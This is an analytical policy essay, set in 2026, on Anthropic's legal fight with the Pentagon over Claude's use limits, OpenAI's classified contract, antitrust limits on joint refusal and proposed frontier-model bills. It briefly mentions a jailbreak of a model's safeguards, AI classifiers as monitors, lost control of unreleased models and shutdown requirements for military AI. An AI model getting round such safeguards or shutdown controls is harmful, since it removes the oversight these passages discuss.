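Anthropic waited 200 days for the Washington court's decision and lost. By then the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed, so even a win would have come too late to keep the models in place. If the full court now reverses the decision, Anthropic will regain the right to compete for Pentagon work, but the Pentagon can still choose other companies. The main benefit of suing was therefore to limit the damage to Anthropic's other business, and a lab that mostly wants to keep an unwilling customer has little to gain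 in court.

Henderson sat on the panel that refused Anthropic's request for a stay in April but sided with the company in September, so losing an early request for a stay does not mean that the judges have rejected the case. Anthropic had more outside support than the government, but this did not settle the case. Fourteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein, the law professor, also filed one. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

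Anthropic's public statements helped it in one court and hurt it in the other. Lin treated them as protected speech and used officials' angry reaction to them as her main evidence of retaliation. In the D.C. Circuit, Katsas quoted the company's descriptions of its model. Amodei had written that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had described the principles it learns. Such descriptions are meant to reassure people that Claude is safe, but they can suggest to a military buyer that Claude will sometimes put its own principles ahead of orders. A lab can reduce that risk by publishing what it trains a model to do and giving each government customer test results showing what its version will refuse.

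If the majority's reading survives, the Pentagon could also treat other labs' trained refusals as a supply-chain risk, even if those labs have accepted an "any lawful use" clause. Every frontier lab trains its models to decline some requests. Officials would still have to find that excluding a lab was necessary for national security, but courts defer heavily to such findings. The Pentagon could therefore tolerate refusals from suppliers it likes and exclude a supplier it dislikes for the same behavior.

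An official who wants to exclude a lab in the future will probably use section 4713 alone. Only the D.C. Circuit could hear such a case, so Lin's reasoning about section 3252 would not control it. The official could also delay notice by citing urgency and, under the majority's reading, would not need to show that the lab meant any harm.

Congress could block this route. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill in July contained language that would stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Congress would have to put that limit in both statutes to protect labs fully.

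## What refusal achieves when other suppliers accept

Neither court could make the Pentagon buy Claude, and other labs were ready to sell to it. Critics argue that refusal is pointless in this situation, because a rival supplies the same thing and the lab that refused loses money and influence without making anybody safer. This argument does not apply to a company that refuses because it wants no part in work it thinks is wrong. But a lab that refuses to prevent harm needs some reason to think its refusal will change, or at least delay, what the customer can do.

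### Google and Project Maven

Google faced this problem in 2018 over Project Maven, whose software picked out objects in military drone video, according to Hsu's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, which kept Google's name out of view. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

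In April 2018 about 4,000 employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work because "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). A dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. Google would not pursue similar contracts either, according to a staff email quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

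The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Google's contract ended in March 2019, and by December Palantir had taken over the work, according to The Next Web (2019). Maven grew into a system the Army uses to analyze satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data. Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army, according to Tech Policy Press. Claude later became part of Maven, and after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, Maven's users got ChatGPT and Grok. Google's departure may have slowed the program, but Maven still grew far beyond drone video.

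The petition had a longer effect on Google's own policy. A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should support national security.

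That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon awards (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Google's Gemini was already on the military platform GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok joined it in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Google employees had won a decision in 2018, but later managers were free to reverse it, and in spring 2026 the company signed a new Pentagon AI contract despite another employee backlash. Nolan judged that the staff now had limited leverage (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

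### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Two of them, against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, are also Anthropic's. The third is against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI published some of the contract's wording on February 28 and added to it on March 2.

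| Subject | As announced on February 28 | After the March 2 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change announced |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |
| High-stakes decisions | The model may not make decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No change announced |
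| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law | Also bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | Not mentioned in the published wording | They would need a new agreement |

The clause on weapons forbids only what existing rules already forbid. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the Pentagon decides that a weapon needs no human control, the clause does not forbid using it that way.

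OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

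The first surveillance clause had the same weakness, but the amendment seems to go beyond existing law. It bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with purchased data, the lawful practice Amodei had objected to. But the ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government could read as permission for anything legal. It also covers only intentional surveillance, so it does not address Amodei's other worry, that a model might collect more about Americans than the analyst had asked for.

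Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. The Intercept (2026) found the amended deal unconvincing too, and thought OpenAI's muddled messages raised more questions about how readily it would do the government's bidding. OpenAI replied that critics should not judge the contract alone, because the company also relied on existing law and its own controls.

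Those controls are the main difference from Anthropic's arrangement, under which the company could not see how the military used Claude on classified networks. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that the company operates, including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it will not supply a model without safety training and could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

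OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on the device. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected. In that case, the argument depends on safety systems and staff detecting the use.

The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an early draft and said the department removed the wording after the company rejected it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the papers marked them as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document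 was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. Even if OpenAI is right about the final text, the Pentagon did ask, so a lab that accepts "all lawful purposes" can still expect pressure over how it trains its models.

Less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted for classified work. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that The Intercept's documents cover the 2025 agreements of all four labs, but that in September it was still waiting for the other labs' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract. Those terms matter because a customer with several suppliers can send each task to the one with the loosest terms. OpenAI's ban on purchased data protects Americans only if the Pentagon cannot do the same analysis with Grok or Gemini.

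### When a refusal changes the outcome

A refusal has more effect if the substitute is worse. Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, as Vincent reported. He had pushed for the switch and was still fighting Anthropic in court, so he had reason to praise the replacements. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. But that official mostly blamed the military platform, which does not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The same limits would have slowed Claude too.

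If a lab refuses and the government uses a weaker model instead, whether the result is safer depends on why the lab objected. A weaker model makes mass surveillance less effective, which is what a lab that objects to surveillance wants. But if the lab objects because models are too unreliable to choose targets, a weaker substitute could kill more people by mistake. Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons therefore made sense only if the Pentagon would hold back from building them, or if rivals' models were at least as reliable as Claude.

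The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, though it finished moving Maven well before that. It kept using Claude in the meantime, so the refusal caused no sudden gap. Anthropic acted responsibly toward troops who relied on the model by offering to help with the handover, but the offer also made the refusal less disruptive.

The next lab to refuse will probably have less leverage. In February, officials were still negotiating because they needed Claude immediately. A supplier that refuses now is one of at least three, and the Pentagon is already running the others' models. Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that its top priority was to have several.

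Rivals can make a refusal more effective by insisting on similar limits. The talks with Anthropic reportedly collapsed on February 27 because the Pentagon wanted to analyze bulk data on Americans. Three days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording against deliberate surveillance with purchased data. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed what a competitor supplied, because OpenAI's critics had learned from the dispute which gap to look for. The evidence is not conclusive, since the account of the collapse seems to come from Anthropic's side, and officials may have found it easier to make the promise to a company they were not angry with.

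The dispute could also have led Congress to set limits that bind every supplier. Its first attempt failed in March, when a House committee rejected an amendment prompted by the dispute, with support split along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise military AI systems and shut them down, and that the systems keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association noted that it also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.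 The draft assigns the testing of these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The draft is less specific about surveillance than several bills from individual Democrats. Anthropic needed legislation most on this issue, because it accepted that some of the surveillance it feared was legal. The dispute contributed little to the rest of the draft either. The rule about human judgment comes from a 2023 Pentagon directive, and members of both parties had proposed the nuclear ban that year.

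The House passed its own bill on July 22 in a largely party-line vote, according to MeriTalk. The bill calls for little more on autonomous weapons than an updated policy that follows existing law on human involvement in nuclear launches. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office said she voted against it partly because it did too little to constrain how the military could be used. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to add limits. Eight months after Anthropic refused, Congress was debating military AI in more detail, but the refusal had not produced a law.

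### Whether a lab can do more from inside

A lab that thinks refusal will fail can accept and try to influence the customer. OpenAI can point to some results. It got the surveillance amendment within days and, if its account of the draft contract is right, persuaded the Pentagon to drop "minimal refusal rates". It also expected to join a Pentagon working group with other labs and cloud providers. All four labs' 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, so a supplier can learn things about military AI that an outsider can't.

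OpenAI's influence was limited from the start. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, but Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The surveillance amendment also followed a public backlash, so public pressure may have done as much as OpenAI's direct access to the Pentagon.

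OpenAI's classifiers can check requests passing through its cloud, which is much more than Anthropic could do. But a classifier often cannot tell what a request is for. An analyst who asks a model to match phone locations to names may type nearly the same words whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to protesters in Ohio. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about the purpose, but the military may not tell them, and secrecy rules would probably stop them from warning the public if they disliked the answer. The staff also cannot see work the Pentagon gives to another lab's model.

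If OpenAI found a violation, it could block the request or end the contract. It would then be roughly where Anthropic was in February, facing a customer with other suppliers. It might be more exposed than Anthropic to an exclusion under section 4713, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted a lab's built-in restrictions as a security risk and OpenAI can change its controls while the military is using the model. The Pentagon's lawyers had accused Anthropic of wanting that kind of power, which it did not have. Officials have so far tolerated OpenAI having it, which suggests that they care less about technical control than about whether they trust the supplier.

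Accepting makes most sense when the lab runs the model itself, can detect the use it fears, and would withdraw if it found that use. A lab that hands over a model it cannot monitor gains little by accepting except a chance to argue with the government.

### Refusing together

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits in February, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or settle for a weaker model. More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to *Unprecedented AI Industry Alliance Backs Anthropic in Legal Fight Against the Pentagon* (2026). The brief helped Anthropic in court, but the Pentagon still had other suppliers because the employees' companies kept selling to the military.

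The companies would have taken a legal risk by agreeing to refuse together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each lab may reject a contract term on its own, but promising rivals that it will do so can be illegal, even if the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

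A second case began in 1983, when Washington lawyers who defended poor people jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, although the lawyers said they were also defending their clients' rights. AI labs that jointly refused to help with surveillance could answer that they were not asking for more money. That might work, because the court had treated boycotts for political rights more leniently than boycotts for profit, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on it.

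A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 shows how little it may take for competitors to be sued. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down for safety, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had publicly agreed. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint draws on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

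The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors who behave alike have not necessarily conspired. Executives can also praise the same idea in public without promising one another anything. But the quick replies to Amodei give the plaintiffs more evidence than similar behavior alone would. His essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and the plaintiffs can cite that request as a sign that he saw the legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

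Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Courts have long protected competitors that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to ban a military use that they could not safely agree among themselves to refuse.

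AI labs are unlikely to get a broad antitrust exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the labs' sincerity in asking for regulation and an antitrust shield at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A narrower Senate bill from July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), includes an exemption for joint work on AI security. The bill defines threats such as stolen model weights and hidden backdoors, so it would probably not cover an agreement about which government contracts to accept.

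In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Because of this uncertainty, company lawyers often will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems, according to Just Security. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks they are too cautious, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

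A lab that wants its rivals to set the same limits can publish its own, with its reasons, as Anthropic did, and let each rival decide independently. It should not make its refusal conditional on theirs or discuss with them what terms to offer the Pentagon. Other labs may still adopt the same limits, particularly if their employees and customers press them to, but any one of them can take the contract instead.

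## Whether a company or a government should have the last word

Even if a lab's refusal would change what the government does, the lab may have no right to make that choice for everyone else. Hegseth wrote in his post of February 27, which the California court reproduced, that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei accepts much of this. He had written a day earlier that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two men disagree about whether a supplier makes a military decision when it attaches conditions to its product.

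### The case for obeying

Hegseth argues that voters should be able to remove whoever decides how the country defends itself. He also argues that a supplier who limits the military's use of a product takes some of those decisions away from officials, and so should drop the limits. The claim about suppliers is weaker, because a company that turns down a sale decides nothing for the country if the military can buy the same thing elsewhere. In February, though, the Pentagon had few other models for classified work, so Anthropic's limits came closer to setting policy.

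The argument is stronger for orders, because Congress has usually given an official the power to issue them. But Judge Lin held that Hegseth had exceeded the powers Congress gave him, so by suing, Anthropic was also defending limits set by elected legislators.

Officials may also know things the lab does not. In June they reportedly had a finding from the NSA and a suspicion about a China-linked group. A lab that judges an order only by the evidence it has seen may wrongly conclude that there is no more. But secrecy need not stop officials from telling the company itself. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, so if that was still valid, officials could have briefed some of its staff. In Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, the defense researcher Vincent Carchidi found it curious that Anthropic's statement did not mention the China-linked group,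 since officials would plausibly have told the company about it. When officials could safely share evidence and don't, a lab has less reason to assume that the evidence is strong.

Labs also have a great deal of money at stake when they judge their own products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued against entrusting Amodei with so much power. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and took this as a lesson for AI. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to senators that labs had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control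 of unreleased models.

This is a good reason to distrust a lab that wants to keep a model on sale, as Anthropic did in June. It is a weaker reason to distrust one that turns down business, as Anthropic did in February, although a refusal can also attract customers and recruits. The Pentagon also had an interest in that dispute, as a buyer that wanted better terms. In their letter, ARI and its allies asked Congress for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Both would leave less to the judgment of companies and individual officials.

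A lab that has asked for a regulator has a further reason to obey. On June 10, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Two days later, a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline. If labs accept regulation only when they like the result, officials will doubt that they ever wanted it, and other labs will feel free to ignore orders too. Forecast International thought the essay might have hurt Anthropic in court, because Amodei had named cybersecurity as a ground for blocking a model and outside assessment as the evidence. But supporting regulation is a reason not to defy a regulator and hardly a reason not to protest or sue, just as someone who supports having courts can still appeal a conviction.

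The last argument for obeying is that conflict can end cooperation on safety testing. After Trump's post in February, the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether that work included safety tests, but private testers would struggle to replace the agency's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic despite its break with the Pentagon. In the weeks before it released Fable 5, the company tested the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations, for thousands of hours in total. But officials badly wanted to understand Anthropic's newest models, and a lab with less impressive ones might not get the same treatment.

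### The case for resisting

Amodei's main argument to the Pentagon was that developers know best how their models fail, but their knowledge has gaps. Fable 5's safeguards had been tested for many hours, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them. Amodei also admits that Anthropic's voluntary safety rules have several times required work on things that mattered little and failed to cover some of the biggest risks. And even a developer who knows how often a model picks the wrong target does not know what a commander would do without the model, or how often tired soldiers make the same mistake. A developer's warning about errors deserves weight, but it does not settle whether the military should accept those errors.

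Another argument is that the law lags behind what AI makes possible, so an "any lawful use" clause protects people only as well as old laws do. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, while in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He is concerned about the government buying Americans' data in bulk, and he fears that a fully automated drone army would carry out illegal orders that trained soldiers might refuse.

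Michael replies that a gap in the law gives no company the right to fill it. A supplier can answer that its contract limits apply only to its own product, and that Congress can make them irrelevant at any time by legislating. Amodei has proposed such laws, which would close the loophole for purchased data, ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and perhaps let a legal panel or the courts switch such weapons off. If Congress debated and rejected these proposals, the argument that the law is outdated would be much weaker, because legislators would have considered AI and decided. One House committee rejected an amendment in March, but that is far less than a decision by Congress.

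Amodei also warns that some harm may be permanent, including repression by a government that uses AI to entrench itself. A lab that wrongly refuses a contract term can sign it later, but nobody can bring back a civilian killed because a model chose the wrong target. Refusing could also do permanent harm if Trump was right when he said in his February post that Anthropic's refusal put American lives at risk. So could leaving a model online if attackers used it to shut down a hospital. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about whichever mistake can't be reversed, which won't always be the one the lab fears.

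Officials may also act from favoritism or to gather power. Lin's finding of retaliation is the best evidence that this happens. The evidence about the June order is weaker. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly did not plan to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests they were worried about what the models could do as well as who made them.

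The best reply is that companies gather power too. Amodei concedes this, citing the East India Company, and writes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. One check he offers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, though voters have no say in who sits on it.

Finally, obedience can set a practical precedent, since officials may repeat whatever worked. In its June protest, Anthropic warned against applying the order's standard to every lab. Obeying sets no legal precedent, but losing a lawsuit does, as other labs may find after the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's bill to license advanced models as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. If this is right, an arrangement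 that labs accepted informally could become permanent.

### Tightening and loosening limits

Under one simple rule, labs would obey orders to tighten a model's limits and resist demands to loosen them. A lab usually recovers more easily from restricting a model needlessly than from permitting something dangerous. Following the rule also tends to reduce a lab's sales, whether it is obeying or resisting, so critics would find it harder to accuse the lab of acting for money.

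One counterexample to the simple rule is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to ease limits meant for the general public so that the agency could do its job. In an email sent in December or later and quoted by the California court, the company still called the problem "almost resolved". Under the simple rule, Anthropic would have left the limits in place and kept obstructing the agency's work to control disease.

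Anthropic was right to ease those limits because it knew who was asking and why, and it could help one agency without giving the public the same access. The Pentagon's demand was different because Anthropic could not see what the military would do with Claude, and the people surveillance would harm were not its customers. A defender of the rule could therefore narrow it to demands to loosen a limit for everyone or for purposes the lab cannot check.

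Tightening limits can also weaken defenses against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, credits the earlier model Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If the government takes such a model away from defenders, attackers who have another one can keep using it. In June the damage was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available and some organizations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. The harm from a longer order would depend on how good a model attackers could get elsewhere.

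An official can also use safety as a pretext for an order. In June Axios noted the oddity that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for the government to use, while Commerce treated its models as too dangerous for foreigners. Both measures restricted who could use Claude, so a lab that always accepted tighter limits would have accepted both. Lin found that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was a punishment, although the D.C. Circuit accepted the security reasons for a separate exclusion. The export order looks less like a pretext, because Sacks quickly said that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and an official who mainly wants to hurt a company has little reason to name a condition it can meet.

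The rule is a reasonable first guess about which mistake would do more harm. A lab still has to find out who would use the model with looser restrictions, or who would lose access to the model it withdraws.

### Amodei's standard and the June order

Amodei wants the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. It could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

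Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggested possible limits on the regulator's power. The regulator could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing risk report or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. It might have to ask a court for a penalty instead of imposing one itself. In an emergency it could act at once, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic offered these as options for legislators to combine, so its support did not depend on their adopting every one.

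| What the standard calls for | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| One of four named dangers | Officials feared cyberattacks, which are on the list |
| Assessment by a qualified outside body | Amazon found the jailbreak, and the NSA reportedly confirmed it |
| A finding that the risk remains despite safeguards | Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger |
| Equal treatment of equally capable models | Only Anthropic received an order, though OpenAI later accepted limits at the government's request |
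| Quick review by a court | Anthropic could apply for a license or appeal within Commerce |

The outside assessment is the hardest part to judge. Forecast International was willing to count Amazon's work as an outside assessment, but Anthropic's framework says an evaluator must not have a financial interest in the developer, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. The NSA would have been a better choice, since the framework allows a government agency to be the evaluator. However, the NSA had about a day, and the framework treats an evaluation as defective if the evaluator had too little time.

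The order also came ten days after the administration had set up its own procedure. On June 2 Trump had given officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models needed special treatment. Forecast International thought it almost certain that they had not finished when the order came. Officials could answer that a dangerous model should not stay online while they design a test, and Anthropic's framework allows emergency measures for that reason. But Lutnick's order had no expiry date, and no judge had to approve it afterward.

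Anthropic's lobbying has made its standard harder to take at face value. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. By October, critics were instead accusing it of wanting weak rules. Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to legislators, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would also place outside evaluators inside labs and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Legislators have good reason to consult a developer about how to test models, but less reason to let it draft the limits on their power to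 stop a model's release.

### What three bills would change

Rozenshtein argued in June that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Three proposals would do so, but none had become law by December 4. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

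The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act addressed sudden orders like the one in June. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In an emergency, the secretary could act on a preliminary determination, but would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger left no time. An emergency order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

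Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Some of the evidence would come from independent verification organizations, which Commerce would license. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one, and it would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

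Under these rules Anthropic would have received a written reason and a hearing, but it might not have got Fable 5 back any sooner, since the model was offline for 18 days and an emergency order could have lasted 45. Commerce might also have avoided the rules. Under the bill, federal officials had to use an emergency order to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick had cited a different risk, that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, so he could have argued that export law still applied.

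Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version stopped states from adding some rules on catastrophic risk, while the new one leaves stronger state laws in place, so the emergency provisions may also have changed. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would also rely on independent organizations for evidence. Most disputes would then happen before customers depended on the model, as with GPT-5.6. But requiring approval can shift the burden of proof. Officials could wait for the lab to show that a model is safe instead of having to show that it is dangerous, and a hostile official might block the model just by delaying a decision.

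The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Jacobs's office announced the outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An official considering an order could then use the government's own test results instead of relying on a call from an investor. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

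The timetable is a weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might be able to stop a model without the standards and evaluators meant to inform the decision.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. External audits may provide some evidence sooner, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. All three proposals aim to stop dangerous models, so they would do little to help a lab when a government customer presses it to drop a use restriction.

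### What evidence can settle

Many of these disagreements are about facts. Tests can show how often a model picks the wrong target, or whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new. Emails and drafts can help a judge decide whether officials acted out of spite. Observers will also be able to see if labs that fight the government keep losing access to its testers. Neither winning an election nor building a model makes someone right about such things. An independent evaluator with access to both sides' evidence would judge them better than the government or the lab.

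Some questions are about values, and no test can settle them: how much privacy Americans should give up for security, how many mistaken deaths are acceptable in a war, and who should decide when Congress has not legislated. Officials acting within the law have a better claim than a company to answer these questions for the country. But a company does not have to sell them the means to carry out their decisions unless a valid order requires it to. Some considerations involve both facts and values. For example, whether a harm can be undone is a question of fact, but people who agree on the answer can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to avoid the harm.

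A lab can find out what kind of objection it has by asking what would change its mind. Amodei says he opposes fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are unreliable. If Anthropic still refused once a model made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers and worked under proper oversight, its objection would be moral. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", so a more accurate model would not resolve his objection. If Congress debated such surveillance and expressly allowed it, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up, and its remaining objection would be that it wanted no part in the surveillance.

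## Making the decision and carrying it out

A lab that knows what kind of objection it has must still decide how to respond, sometimes within hours. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. That is too little time to agree on who decides, find an outside tester or learn which official to call, so a lab should do these things before any demand arrives.

A lab can borrow much of the procedure from the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, a framework that technology companies share with human rights groups, investors and academics. Member companies follow it when governments demand users' data or want content removed, and independent assessors check on them every two years. The guidelines do not cover orders to withdraw or retrain a model, but most of the steps apply to those orders too.

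### Before any demand arrives

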